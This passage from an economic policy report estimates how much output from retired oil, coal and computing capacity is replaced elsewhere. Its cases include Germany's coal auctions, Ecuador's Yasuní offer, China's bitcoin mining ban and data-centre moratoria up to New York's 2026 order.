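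*Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022), a paper from the Ivey Energy Centre, estimates leakage of only 23% for a hypothetical retirement of 250,000 barrels a day in Alberta's oil sands. The estimate is low mainly because it assumes that producers outside Alberta have a supply elasticity of 0.15. With an elasticity of 0.42 and everything else unchanged, leakage would be about 45%. Elsewhere the paper itself suggests 0.4 as a benchmark, and it cites a study of the oil sands by Bošković and Leach that found leakage of 65%. For a permanent closure, a figure near 57% is easier to defend than 23%.

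The Ivey paper also argues that leakage should be lower when oil is expensive, because new deposits then cost producers more to bring in. Fewer of the fields on offer would have stayed unused even if nobody bought them. But owners would presumably ask for more money, so a high oil price doesn't necessarily make it a good time to buy.

### Barrels and emissions

The 57% counts barrels. A replacement barrel may cause more or less pollution than the retired one, so leakage in emissions can differ. For each barrel retired, Prest and colleagues calculate:

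**net cut in emissions = emissions of the retired barrel − L × emissions of the replacement barrel**

where L is the leakage rate in barrels. They used data on 586 oil and gas fields, which together produce about two-thirds of the world's supply. The data cover emissions from production through to burning the fuel, in kilograms of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

| Retired barrel | Its emissions (kg) | Replacement barrel | Net cut (kg) | Leakage in barrels | Leakage in emissions |
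|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 520 | World average | 220 | 57% | 57% |
| Light oil | 500 | World average | 200 | 57% | 60% |
| Canadian oil sands | 650 | World average | 350 | 57% | 46% |
| Canadian oil sands | 650 | Other oil sands | 280 | 57% | 57% |

The net cut is therefore about 40% to 50% of the retired barrel's emissions, and slightly more for oil sands if cleaner oil replaces them. Choosing fields carefully has a limited effect, because about three-quarters of the emissions come from using the oil, and these emissions vary little from field to field.

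Which fields look worst also depends on the period over which the buyer measures the warming from methane, a gas that warms the climate strongly but breaks down within decades. Measured over 100 years, emissions from oil from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico are about average. Measured over 20 years, they are higher, at 680 kg a barrel, almost the same as those of oil sands.

Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the 1.53 million simulations that Prest and colleagues ran. This result partly reflects their formula, which always keeps leakage in barrels below 100%, so emissions can rise only when the replacement oil is much dirtier than the oil it replaces. The simulations test the formula's inputs, but not whether it omits a way for lost output to be replaced. Prest and colleagues also had to guess which fields would respond, because past data don't show this. They assumed that each field's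 chance of supplying the replacement is proportional to its output.

The calculation also omits emissions from whatever buyers use instead of oil. For example, an electric car charged from the average world grid still causes about a third of the emissions per mile of a petrol car. Counting these emissions would make the net cut a little smaller.

A cut in compute would also need two measures of leakage, one for chips and one for risk. Half of the retired chips might reappear abroad, but the danger they pose would depend on who runs them and for what purpose. If the new owners take fewer precautions than the old ones, leakage in risk is higher than leakage in chips.

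### Replacement through drilling rigs

A drilling ban also leaves rigs without work, which the price formula doesn't take into account. Deepwater rigs float, and oil companies rent them for an average of about $360,000 a day, usually for around six months. When a job ends, a special ship can carry the rig to another ocean.

In *Supply-Side Climate Policies and Capital Reallocation*, Vreugdenhil studied how drilling bans lead rigs to move. If the United States bans some drilling, rig owners there lose customers, and some move their rigs abroad. More rigs then compete for work in the new location, so hiring one becomes cheaper or quicker, and oil companies drill wells that they would otherwise have skipped. This can happen without a change in the oil price. A higher oil price also leads foreign companies to want more rigs, but that raises the cost of hiring one, while an influx of idle rigs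 lowers it.

Vreugdenhil had records of where deepwater rigs were from 2008 to July 2015, whether they were working and, for 1,211 contracts, what they earned. In his model, oil companies decide whether to drill and which of three grades of rig to hire, and owners of idle rigs choose among eight regions. He used the rigs' movements to estimate how profitable each region was for their owners, and hire prices to estimate how much a better rig was worth on a difficult well. He had data on wells only in the United States, so he inferred the mix of wells elsewhere from prices and from how busy the rigs were.

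He then simulated a ban on roughly the most complex third of wells worldwide. The table shows how many extra tonnes of carbon dioxide are emitted elsewhere for every 100 tonnes that the ban saves directly.

| Where the ban applies | Other wells in the same area (slippage) | Wells elsewhere (leakage) | Loss of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 26 | 37% |
| United States, Europe, Australia and South America | 8 | 9 | 17% |
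| Whole world | 11 | 0 | 11% |

When Vreugdenhil made all rigs and all wells identical, the loss from a US ban doubled to 74%. In the full model, the most advanced rigs suit difficult wells and are worth less to their owners on the simple wells that remain legal. Simple wells also tend to yield less oil. No owner in the simulations scraps a rig, because even an idle rig is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and its scrap value is about $5 million.

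These are simulated responses to a hypothetical ban. The United States suspended deepwater drilling in 2010, but Vreugdenhil left that period out when he estimated the model. He assumed that nobody builds new rigs. The three bans ranked in the same order under large changes in his other assumptions, including the cost of towing, so the benefit of wider coverage is more certain than the exact percentages.

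The 37% is a loss within deepwater drilling, before other oil producers respond to the price, so the two routes compound. If a US ban removes 100 barrels and reallocated rigs bring back 37, the reduction falls to 63. If the oil-price route then replaces 57% of those 63, the net reduction is 27 barrels. This calculation may count some leakage twice, since long-run supply elasticities probably include some movement of rigs, but it suggests that the price formula alone can underestimate leakage when a scheme leaves equipment intact.

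Chips are easier to ship than rigs, and they are less specialised, since the same chip can run many kinds of model. The simulation with identical rigs may therefore be the closer analogy for a rule that bans using chips at home but lets owners sell them abroad, though the new owners would still need power and data-centre space.

### Germany's coal auctions

Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal-fired power by 2038. Owners of hard-coal plants, and later of small plants burning lignite (a softer coal), could bid for a payment to stop burning coal early. Each winner received the amount it bid.

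Germany's first tender to close coal capacity attracted plenty of bids. *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), from the German energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists 11 winning bids totaling 4,788 megawatts, against a target of 4,000. The owners received €317 million, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Germany awards EUR 317 million in coal capacity closure tender* (2020), or about €66,000 per megawatt.

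Later rounds were less competitive. Too few owners bid in the third, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) gives an average price of about €103,000 per megawatt, with bids ranging from zero to €155,000. Clean Energy Wire reported that the seventh and last round sought 542 megawatts and got about 280, at €45,000 to €85,000 per megawatt. The seven rounds covered about 10.7 gigawatts in total.

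Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) explains that the regulator would make up the shortfall by banning coal burning, without compensation, at the oldest plants on its list. The ban fell on a single plant of nearly 780 megawatts, although only 262 megawatts were missing, and would take effect after 30 months. An owner who held out for a better price therefore risked getting no payment.

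Germany's coal phase-out auctions had cost about €700 million by February 2023, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). That is modest for so much capacity, but it pays for the gross reduction. Other German plants run for longer to replace some of the lost electricity, and imports replace some of it too.

Events during the auctions may have increased replacement inside Germany. Frontier Economics' *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down*, a consultancy analysis, reports that modern plants were the first to close. If older, less efficient plants ran longer to replace them, each unit of electricity they generated would have caused more emissions. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* describes how the government later let plants that were due to close return to the market temporarily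 during the energy crisis. Power prices were so high by then that owners also had little reason to bid in the auctions.

*Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2021) uses an estimate by Pahle and colleagues that 55% of the fall in Germany's emissions in 2020 would be offset by higher emissions elsewhere in Europe. The 55% applies to the fall in Germany's total emissions, which already includes extra generation by other German plants. For example, if closed plants had emitted 100 tonnes and the remaining German plants emit 20 more, Germany's emissions fall by 80 tonnes, other countries add 44, and the net reduction is 36. The estimate dates from 2019, before the first auction, so it is a forecast and does not account for the energy crisis.

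Carbon leakage can exceed 100% here too. In an illustration by Perino and colleagues, foreign plants replace 67% of the lost electricity but emit twice as much per unit as the plants they replace, so carbon leakage is 133%. This outcome was unlikely in Germany because it was closing coal plants, which are among the dirtiest.

### What happens to the freed permits

Power stations and factories in 30 European countries need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. When the total number of permits is fixed, other emitters use the permits that a closed plant no longer needs, either at once or in a later year. Until 2018, this "waterbed effect" cancelled the whole benefit of closing a plant, whatever the leakage rate.

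A reform in 2018 changed this. If companies hold more than 833 million unused permits at the end of a year, the European Union moves some of the permits it would have auctioned next into a reserve. The amount is 24% of the unused stock a year at first and 12% later. From 2023 the EU cancels any permits in the reserve above a certain limit. A plant that closes early adds to the unused stock, so the EU holds back more permits and eventually cancels them.

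Suppose a closure leaves one permit unused in 2020, and the stock stays above the threshold until 2030. The reserve absorbs 24% of what is left of that permit in each of the first two years, then 12% in each of the next eight. That leaves 0.76² × 0.88⁸, or about 21%, for another company to use. For a permit left unused in 2025, the remainder is 0.88⁵, or 53%. From 2030 the reserve absorbs nothing, so the waterbed effect returns to 100%.

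Perino and colleagues combine the two losses by multiplying the shares that remain after each. For 2020, this gives 45% × 79%, or 36%. The table applies the same method to later years, per 100 tonnes cut from German emissions.

| Year of the fall | Extra emissions from replacement abroad | Extra emissions from freed permits | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 9 | 36 |
| 2025 | 55 | 24 | 21 |
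| 2030 or later | 55 | 45 | 0 |

Estimates of when the reserve stops absorbing permits range from 2022 to the late 2030s or beyond. The later it stops, the less of each cut is offset.

Perino and colleagues show that announcing a closure long in advance can raise total emissions. Companies that expect Germany to need fewer permits in the 2030s also expect permits to be cheap then, so they have less reason to save any now. They emit more today, the stock of unused permits shrinks and the EU cancels fewer of them. The table leaves out this effect, which matters for a German law that set closures as late as 2038.

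A national government can also cancel permits itself. The table counts only automatic cancellations through the reserve, so any permits Germany withdrew itself would add to the net reduction. To neutralise the waterbed effect completely, Germany would have to withdraw about 9 permits for every 100 tonnes in 2020, and 45 from 2030. Under a plain fixed limit, cancelling 100 permits would lower total emissions by 100 tonnes whichever plants closed, because the permits set the total. The government would also give up the money from selling them.

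### The cost of a cut that partly leaks

A sceptic can read these figures as evidence that most of the money is wasted. Prest and colleagues consider 100% leakage implausible for oil, because buyers use less when the price rises. Some supporters of drilling in the United States nevertheless claim that leakage is 100%, so leaving American oil in the ground achieves nothing. The sceptic has a much better case on European coal, where the loss was 100% under the fixed limit and could be again once the reserve stops absorbing permits.

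Partial leakage raises the cost of each unit of net reduction. Suppose the owner of an average oil field accepts $10 for every barrel left in the ground. The buyer then pays $23 per barrel of net reduction, or about $45 per tonne of emissions avoided, compared with $19 per tonne before leakage. At the same price per barrel, leaving oil sands in the ground costs about $29 per tonne if average oil replaces them. A buyer who values avoiding a tonne of emissions at $50 should accept either offer, even though production elsewhere replaces more than half of the oil.

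Suppose each megawatt in Germany's first auction would otherwise have emitted 2,000 tonnes a year for another five years, and no other German plant ran longer as a result. At €66,000 per megawatt, the government paid €6.60 per tonne of gross reduction. Replacement abroad raises that to about €15, and the waterbed effect raises it to €18 at the 2020 rate or €31 at the 2025 rate. For comparison, the Dutch government planned a minimum carbon price for power stations that would rise from €12.30 a tonne in 2020 to €31.90 in 2030. On these assumptions, the auction was reasonable value even after losing about two-thirds of its effect. This calculation leaves out higher electricity bills, and the cost per tonne would double if the plants had only half as long left to run.

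Leakage can still change which scheme is cheaper. The auction costs €6.60 a tonne before leakage but €15 once replacement abroad is counted, which is more than a programme that costs €12 a tonne and doesn't leak.

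## What scheme design keeps uncovered producers from filling the gap?

Leakage of 50% doubles the cost of each unit of net reduction, but a government can lower the leakage rate. It can bring more producers into the scheme or buy the foreign capacity that would otherwise be used to fill the gap. It can also cut demand along with supply so that the price does not rise.

### Coverage

Wider coverage lowers s, the uncovered producers' share of output, in the leakage formula s·e / (s·e + d). If supply and demand respond equally to price (e = d), the formula simplifies to s / (s + 1). The price column below uses 0.5 for both elasticities. As before, the figures assume a cap on the covered producers who stay in business.

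| Uncovered share of output | Leakage rate | Price rise from a 1% cut | Gross cut needed for a net cut of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.1% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3% | 150 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.7% | 120 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.8% | 110 |

Each extra percentage point of coverage lowers leakage by more than the one before. But the price also rises further as coverage widens, so staying outside becomes more profitable. The last producers to join therefore reduce leakage the most, but they are probably also the hardest to persuade.

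An estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions in industrialised countries, shows the same pattern. Harstad cites a calculation by Böhringer and Löschel that carbon leakage from the treaty rose from 22% to 28% when the United States dropped out.

A producer's size matters less than its ability to expand. Suppose two countries are outside a scheme and d is 0.5. Country A makes half of world output, but its elasticity of supply is only 0.1 because it has no good sites left. Country B makes a tenth of world output and has an elasticity of 2. Each country's share times its elasticity is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B, so s·e is 0.25 and leakage is 33%. Leakage falls to 29% if A joins the scheme, but to 9% if B joins instead.

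A government that recruits the largest producers first may achieve little. Current output is a poor predictor of which producers will expand, as Colombia's rise in the coffee market showed.

### Buying the deposits that would respond

Harstad's plan to buy foreign fuel deposits lowers e instead of s. Suppose a coalition of countries puts the harm from burning a barrel of oil at $20, and expects its planned cuts to raise the oil price from $60 to $66.

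1. A foreign deposit that costs $60 a barrel to exploit would earn its owner $6 a barrel at the new price. The coalition would pay up to $20 to keep the oil underground, so any price between $6 and $20 benefits both sides.
2. The same reasoning applies to every foreign deposit that costs between $46 and $66 a barrel. The coalition buys them all, including those that would only become profitable once the price rose.
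3. Foreign producers still own deposits that cost less than $46, which they already exploit, and deposits that cost more than $66, which they leave alone. A price rise from $60 to $66 therefore brings out no more foreign oil.
4. The coalition closes its own deposits that cost more than $46. The price rises to $66 and buyers use less, but foreign output doesn't increase. Over this range e is zero, and so is leakage.

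If the deposits are spread evenly over the range, the owners' lost profit averages $10 a barrel, which is half the harm avoided. Buying a deposit that costs only $20 a barrel to exploit would not be worthwhile, because the owner would want at least $46 a barrel.

Unlike a tax on fuel use, the plan also gives factories no reason to move abroad for cheaper fuel. In Harstad's model the coalition doesn't need such a tax, so fuel costs the same inside and outside the coalition.

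Property rights have to be clear enough that each deposit has an owner who can sell it and keep others out. Harstad thinks fossil fuels meet this condition better than forests or clean air, because deposits are physical objects that often belong to governments.

The market for deposits also has to clear, meaning that no two countries could both gain by trading another deposit. *Buy coal?*, the working-paper version, warns that individual sales may happen more or less often than is best for the world, because each sale raises the price of fuel, which helps exporters and hurts importers outside the deal. Once the market clears, every country in the model produces exactly as much fuel as it uses, which is far from true of oil today.

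### Hold-outs, expropriation and strategic buyers

An owner who knows that the coalition would pay $20 has little reason to accept $6. If sellers can dictate the price, they take the coalition's whole gain, and countries have less reason to join it. In a version of Harstad's model with identical countries, only three join when nobody can trade deposits. If the coalition has to compensate each selling country for all its losses, only two join. If it has to compensate only the fuel producers, every country may join, as long as demand responds much less to price than supply does.

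An auction can limit hold-outs when the buyer needs only some of the capacity on offer, as in Germany's early coal rounds. Harstad's coalition wants every deposit in the range, so it can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere. But the plan could still work if a few owners refused. Buying four-fifths of the deposits in the range would lower a foreign elasticity of 0.5 to roughly 0.1. With s at 0.8 and d at 0.5, leakage would fall from 44% to about 14%.

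A deposit also stays inside the country that sold it, and Harstad acknowledges that the government could nationalise it and collect its value a second time. Where this is a risk, he suggests, the coalition could instead lease the deposit, paying the owner to leave it alone for now. The coalition then has to keep paying, and probably pay more whenever the fuel price rises.

A higher fuel price encourages companies to search for new deposits and find cheaper ways of exploiting poor ones. Some may search only to sell what they find to the coalition. Harstad proposes buying unexplored areas or paying countries not to search, though it would be hard to tell which countries would have searched without the payment.

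Later papers question whether the deposit market would clear. A coalition that imports fuel benefits from a low price, which gives it an incentive to close fewer of its own deposits than it should. In Harstad's model this incentive disappears because countries keep trading deposits until the coalition no longer imports or exports fuel. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Buy coal for preservation and act strategically on the fuel market*, point out that the coalition would lose its influence over the price through these extra trades, so other countries would have to compensate it. Unless those countries cooperate, none of them will pay, because each would rather leave it to the others.

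The coalition may also drive down the price of deposits by buying fewer of them. Vogt, Hagen and Eisenack (2020), in *Buy coal, cap gas!*, find that when there are two fuels, this strategic buying distorts the market for both. But in their model all countries are better off when the coalition buys deposits of both fuels than when it buys deposits of one or none. Strategic buying therefore makes Harstad's plan less efficient but isn't a reason to reject it.

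### Ecuador's offer to leave oil underground

In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil beneath part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, untouched if other countries paid. PBS (2013) put the deposit at more than 840 million barrels. Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion, half the revenue it expected to lose. By August 2013 it had received $13 million, plus pledges of $116 million, according to Americas Quarterly, and President Rafael Correa withdrew the offer.

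Ecuador's price was not obviously too high. Leaving the oil underground would have avoided 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $9 a tonne. If other producers replaced 57% of the oil, as in the estimate by Prest and colleagues, the cost would have been about $21 a tonne. In Harstad's model, a coalition acts as a single buyer, but Ecuador needed money from many governments, and each could wait for the others to pay.

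Donors also had reasons to distrust the offer, as Martin and Scholz explain in *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative*. Martin blames Correa's "Plan B", which was to drill if the money didn't arrive. Correa pursued it while Ecuador was still collecting contributions, and in March 2010 he announced steps towards drilling licences. If Ecuador had no intention of drilling, donors would be paying for nothing, but the more seriously it prepared to drill, the less they trusted it to stop.

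Scholz examines why Germany, the largest European donor, withdrew its support in 2010. The development minister argued that payments for protecting forests worked better and that Ecuador couldn't guarantee the oil would stay underground. He also feared that other oil-producing countries would ask for compensation. This last objection applies to Harstad's whole plan, since his coalition would have to pay many such countries.

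Later events support the minister's doubts about a guarantee. In a 2023 referendum, 58.95% of voters chose to end drilling in the area, and the government closed the first of 247 wells a year later (Morales, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*, 2024). In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered a halt. Yet the area produced an average of 1.2 million barrels a month in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026). The campaign group Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) indicates that production was continuing that September. A referendum and a court order didn't stop the drilling, so a promise to donors might not have either. But by then nobody was paying Ecuador to close the wells, and a yearly payment might have given the government a reason to comply.

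The offer could even have raised emissions. UBC's *Yasuní-ITT Project in Ecuador*, a student case study, describes certificates that contributors would receive for the avoided emissions and could use in the European carbon market. If the European Union had accepted them and companies had used them to emit another 400 million tonnes, total emissions would have risen by about 230 million tonnes, because with 57% leakage, leaving the oil in the ground would have saved only about 170 million.

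### Cutting demand at the same time

A government can also keep the price steady by matching its supply cut with an equal cut in demand, for example through stricter fuel-economy standards for cars. Resources for the Future illustrates this with a cut of 3 million barrels of oil a day in supply, demand or both. The table applies the average elasticities from Prest and colleagues (0.42 for supply and 0.33 for demand) to a world market of 100 million barrels a day in which every producer and buyer can respond.

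| Policy | Change in price | Net fall in oil use (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut supply by 3 million | +4% | 1.3 |
| Cut demand by 3 million | −4% | 1.7 |
| Cut both by 3 million | None | 3.0 |

With the supply cut alone, other producers replace 1.7 million barrels. With the demand cut alone, other buyers use an extra 1.3 million.

In this calculation, the combined effect is the sum of the separate ones, 1.3 plus 1.7, although Resources for the Future describes the two policies as having synergies. The government also has to pay for both policies. The main advantage of combining them is that the price stays steady, so rivals get no extra money to invest in new wells and consumers at home don't face a higher world price.

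The cuts in supply and demand also have to match in size and timing. In Resources for the Future's *For Policies That Target Oil Demand and Supply*, the economist Brian Prest warns that an unbalanced approach leads to leakage. If the demand cut in the example were only 2 million barrels, other producers would replace about 0.6 million, and the net fall would be 2.4 million. A new lease to drill on US federal land usually takes more than five years to develop, so refusing leases today would do little to offset a demand cut next year.

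Matching a supply cut with an equal cut in demand may not be the cheapest policy. Resources for the Future cites a study of Norway by Fæhn and colleagues in which the best mix was about two-thirds supply policy and one-third demand policy. Norway can presumably accept some leakage if cutting its own demand further would cost too much. A country that exports nearly everything it produces may have to accept leakage, because its own demand is too small to offset a large supply cut.

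A steadier price may also help hold an agreement together. In *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, Asheim and Harstad (2026) show that a treaty that limits only demand lowers the price of fuel, which makes leaving more rewarding for a country. If a treaty limits only supply, a producer that leaves can sell at the higher price created by the others' restraint. Asheim and Harstad conclude that the most robust treaty balances supply and demand policies.

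To match a cut in computing supply with a cut in demand, the paying jurisdiction would have to limit how much computing power its users consume, including what they rent from abroad. Otherwise the customers of a closed data centre would look for the same service elsewhere.

### The remaining conditions

Wide coverage and a steady price still allow some kinds of replacement, so a scheme also needs rules for the capacity it retires, the producers who stay, new producers, imports and payment.

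| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Destroy the capacity or cancel the right to use it | The owner, a buyer or a later government puts it back to work |
| Cap the participants who stay in business | They expand when the price rises |
| Limit entry | Newcomers build capacity to sell into the market, or to sell to the government |
| Restrict trade at the border | Imports replace what home producers no longer make |
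| Pay after verification | The owner takes the money and keeps producing |

Destruction works better for machines than for oil fields. Nobody can cheaply destroy the oil in a deposit, which is why Harstad considers leasing, but an owner can shred a chip in front of an inspector. The government also has to cancel any right that would let someone replace the machine, such as an unused fishing licence or a freed emission permit.

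A cap on the remaining participants matters most in schemes with wide coverage. It should limit output or total capacity instead of the number of machines, because owners can replace old machines with more powerful ones.

Entry is harder to limit because newcomers haven't signed an agreement. A restart ban, like the one on Dutch livestock farmers, binds only the people who accepted payment. The government can refuse permits for new domestic sites. It can also offer to pay potential entrants abroad, as Harstad suggests for oil exploration, but it would have to pay some who never planned to enter. Controls on chip sales could limit entry more, because few companies make advanced chips.

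A tax on imports can keep foreign producers from filling the gap, as a paired demand cut does. Suppose a country that imports some of its oil closes 100 wells and taxes imports just enough to keep the world price unchanged. Home buyers pay more and reduce their use by the full amount of the lost output, while foreign producers earn what they did before. The remaining home producers earn more, so their output still needs a cap. Without a deposit market, Harstad's coalition also uses an import tax against leakage, and sets it higher when foreign supply is the larger problem.

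Harstad notes that the World Trade Organization permits certain environmental border measures, and that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, allows restrictions on trade with countries that don't comply. He also cites the concern that governments can use environmental arguments as cover for protecting their own industries, which could lead to a trade war. Mehling (2023), in *Supply-Side Crediting to Manage Climate Policy Spillover Effects*, considers the existing remedies for carbon leakage either incompatible with global decarbonisation or difficult to implement. Exempting the industries most exposed to foreign competition, for instance, prevents leakage only by giving up part of the cut.

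Payment after verification would have met one of Germany's objections to the Yasuní offer. The minister preferred forest programmes because they paid for measured results, although Scholz points out that they also paid for some preparation in advance. With a yearly payment, a buyer that finds new drilling loses one year's money instead of the whole price. But the payment has to stay above the profit from drilling. If a government pays $10 a year for each barrel of annual production that an owner gives up, and the profit on a barrel rises from $8 to $15, the owner earns more by drilling again.

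## What have local bans on data centres and cryptocurrency mining done to total computing?

Governments have restricted computing several times, mostly by banning an activity or refusing new sites, without paying the owners. China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest to a natural experiment, because it affected a large part of a worldwide computing network within weeks and analysts could track the network's total computing power. Limits on data centres in Singapore, Dublin, Amsterdam and New York apply to buildings that can house AI chips, but there is much less evidence about where the refused capacity went.

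### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that rapidly guess answers to a numerical puzzle. The winner of each round adds a block of transactions to the public record and collects a reward. The network's hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, measures its computing power. Analysts count it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

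China announced its ban on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and local authorities enforced it over the following months. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point of the total hash rate at 57 EH/s, on 27 June. Just under six months later, on 21 December, the hash rate was 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

The June figure may exaggerate the loss because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly new blocks appear, which varies daily partly by chance. Using another data series, Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, measured a fall of 51% between mid-May and the start of July. Dialogue Earth cites Cambridge data in which bitcoin's electricity use also halved in June.

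Bitcoin's design makes total computing likely to recover after a local ban. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* explains that the network pays out about the same amount of new bitcoin however many machines compete for it. If half the machines stop, each of the others earns twice as much, so miners elsewhere have a reason to add more. In the leakage formula, a fixed total payment means demand has an elasticity of 1.

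China had 46% of the world's hash rate in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. If all of it stopped and foreign miners had a supply elasticity of 1, the total would settle at 73% of its old level, a leakage of 42%. With an elasticity of 10, it would settle at 95%, a leakage of 88%. These figures come from solving for the new balance of supply and demand, because the cut is too large for the simple formula. At an unchanged bitcoin price, the total could recover fully only if foreign miners could expand almost without limit at the same cost, which is easier when Chinese owners are selling their idle machines.

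### Where the machines went

Most of the location data come from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the pools report the countries of their members' internet addresses. The sample covers only 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate and consists mostly of pools that were once headquartered in China. Miners can also disguise their location by connecting through another country. The data show noticeable mining in Germany and Ireland, although the Centre knows of no significant mining in either.

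In these data, Chinese mining fell to zero in July and August 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the US share of the world total rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, while Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. Removing China from the total accounts for much of both increases. If China's 46% had vanished and no machines had moved, the US share would still have risen to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15%.

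Hash rates are more informative than shares. The table uses the Cambridge figures, with some of the hash rates calculated from the published shares.

| Reported hash rate (EH/s) | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 |
| China | 0 | 39.6 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Everywhere else | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| World | 120.7 | 187.6 |

The world total rose by 67 EH/s over these months. China accounts for 40 of that and the United States for 28, and the other changes almost cancel out. If these figures are right, more than half of the recovery after August happened in China, despite its ban. But most of China's return appeared in a single month, and the Cambridge researchers doubt that underground miners could have found or built so many hidden sites that quickly. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped and used foreign addresses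 to hide their location over the summer. In that case, the August figures for other countries are too high, and some of the mining that appeared to leave China never left.

Some of the American growth would have happened without the ban. China's share of the world total had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The US hash rate grew from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 in June. At the same percentage growth rate, it would have reached about 53 by January 2022, but Cambridge recorded 71, so the ban accounts for about 18 of the 45 EH/s that the United States added after June. This estimate is rough, because the June figure may include early arrivals from China, and a record bitcoin price in November would have attracted new machines anyway.

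For the same reason, the return to 194 EH/s doesn't show that leakage was 100%. The network had been growing, so without the ban the total would probably have been well above 194 EH/s by December.

Electricity use is harder to disguise than an internet address. A comparison of China's mining provinces with its other provinces, together with the rise in power use in American mining states, suggests that relocation offset about a third of the ban's effect. Chinese exports of mining machines also rose, and the machines went to established American mining areas. Hash rate could still have recovered fully, because newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity.

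Kazakhstan shows that a host country can absorb only so much mining. Its hash rate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered miners.

The ban's effect on carbon emissions depended on which countries the machines moved to. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* describes a forecast by Sang and colleagues, who assumed all the mining would move. They predicted emissions would fall by 0.2% if it spread in proportion to existing mining, but rise by 4.4% if miners moved to the most profitable places.

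Mining in China has continued. Ultramining's *Bitcoin's Shadow Mining Rises Again in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites an estimate by Luxor, a mining company, that China had 14% of the world's hash rate in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. China's share before the ban, 46% of about 194 EH/s, would have been about 89 EH/s. China may therefore have done more bitcoin computing in 2025 than when mining was legal, although on better machines. The estimate is uncertain, and TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that the public data don't show where in China the machines are.

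### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using a growing share of the small island's land and electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 and has since released new capacity in small, selective rounds. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had almost no data centres in 2021. By 2025 it had hundreds of megawatts of capacity running and plans for several thousand more.

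Displacement from Singapore's pause can explain only part of Johor's growth. If Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of capacity and would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, three years without approvals prevented about 330 megawatts. Even allowing for the rationing that followed, that is far less than Johor's planned capacity. Most of the building in Johor also came after Singapore had lifted the pause, during an AI boom that increased construction in many countries. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had a reason to rent them abroad.

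Some developers marketed Johor as an overflow site for Singapore, so some projects probably moved. Counting them would require a list of customers who sought space in Singapore during the pause and then took it in Johor, because the number can't be worked out from Johor's total capacity.

Around 2022, Ireland's electricity grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that data centre developers shouldn't expect new connections in the Dublin area until about 2028. Companies that already had connection agreements could keep building and filling their sites, so the freeze allowed years of further growth. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from about 5% in 2015 to about 21% in 2023.

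Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019. They resumed a year later, with limits on where developers could build and how much power they could use. In 2022 the Dutch government paused permits for the largest sites everywhere except two areas in the north, where developers could still apply. Other European cities also added data centres in these years, though rising demand would have brought many of them anyway.

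### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to halt construction of large data centres. The governor's order covers sites that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The state's environmental department will not issue them discretionary permits unless it had already judged the application complete. The ban will last up to a year, according to Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), and the governor's office said it would lift the ban once it had finished new environmental standards.

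The order lets existing data centres keep running, and a developer can avoid it by proposing a 49-megawatt site, or several of them. A bill that the legislature passed in June would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts. In late October the governor had not decided whether to sign it and had until the end of the year, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the governor's order to the bill.

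New York is a small part of the market. Data Center Map lists more than 130 data centres there, compared with over 600 in Virginia and about 500 in Texas, according to Reuters. Sites differ enormously in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to capacity. Expensive land and tight power supplies had already limited developers' interest in New York. In May 2026, large users waiting to connect to the state's grid had asked for just over 12 gigawatts, and not all of them were data centres. The queue in Texas was about 474 gigawatts, around 90% of it for data centres (Depp, 2026, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*).

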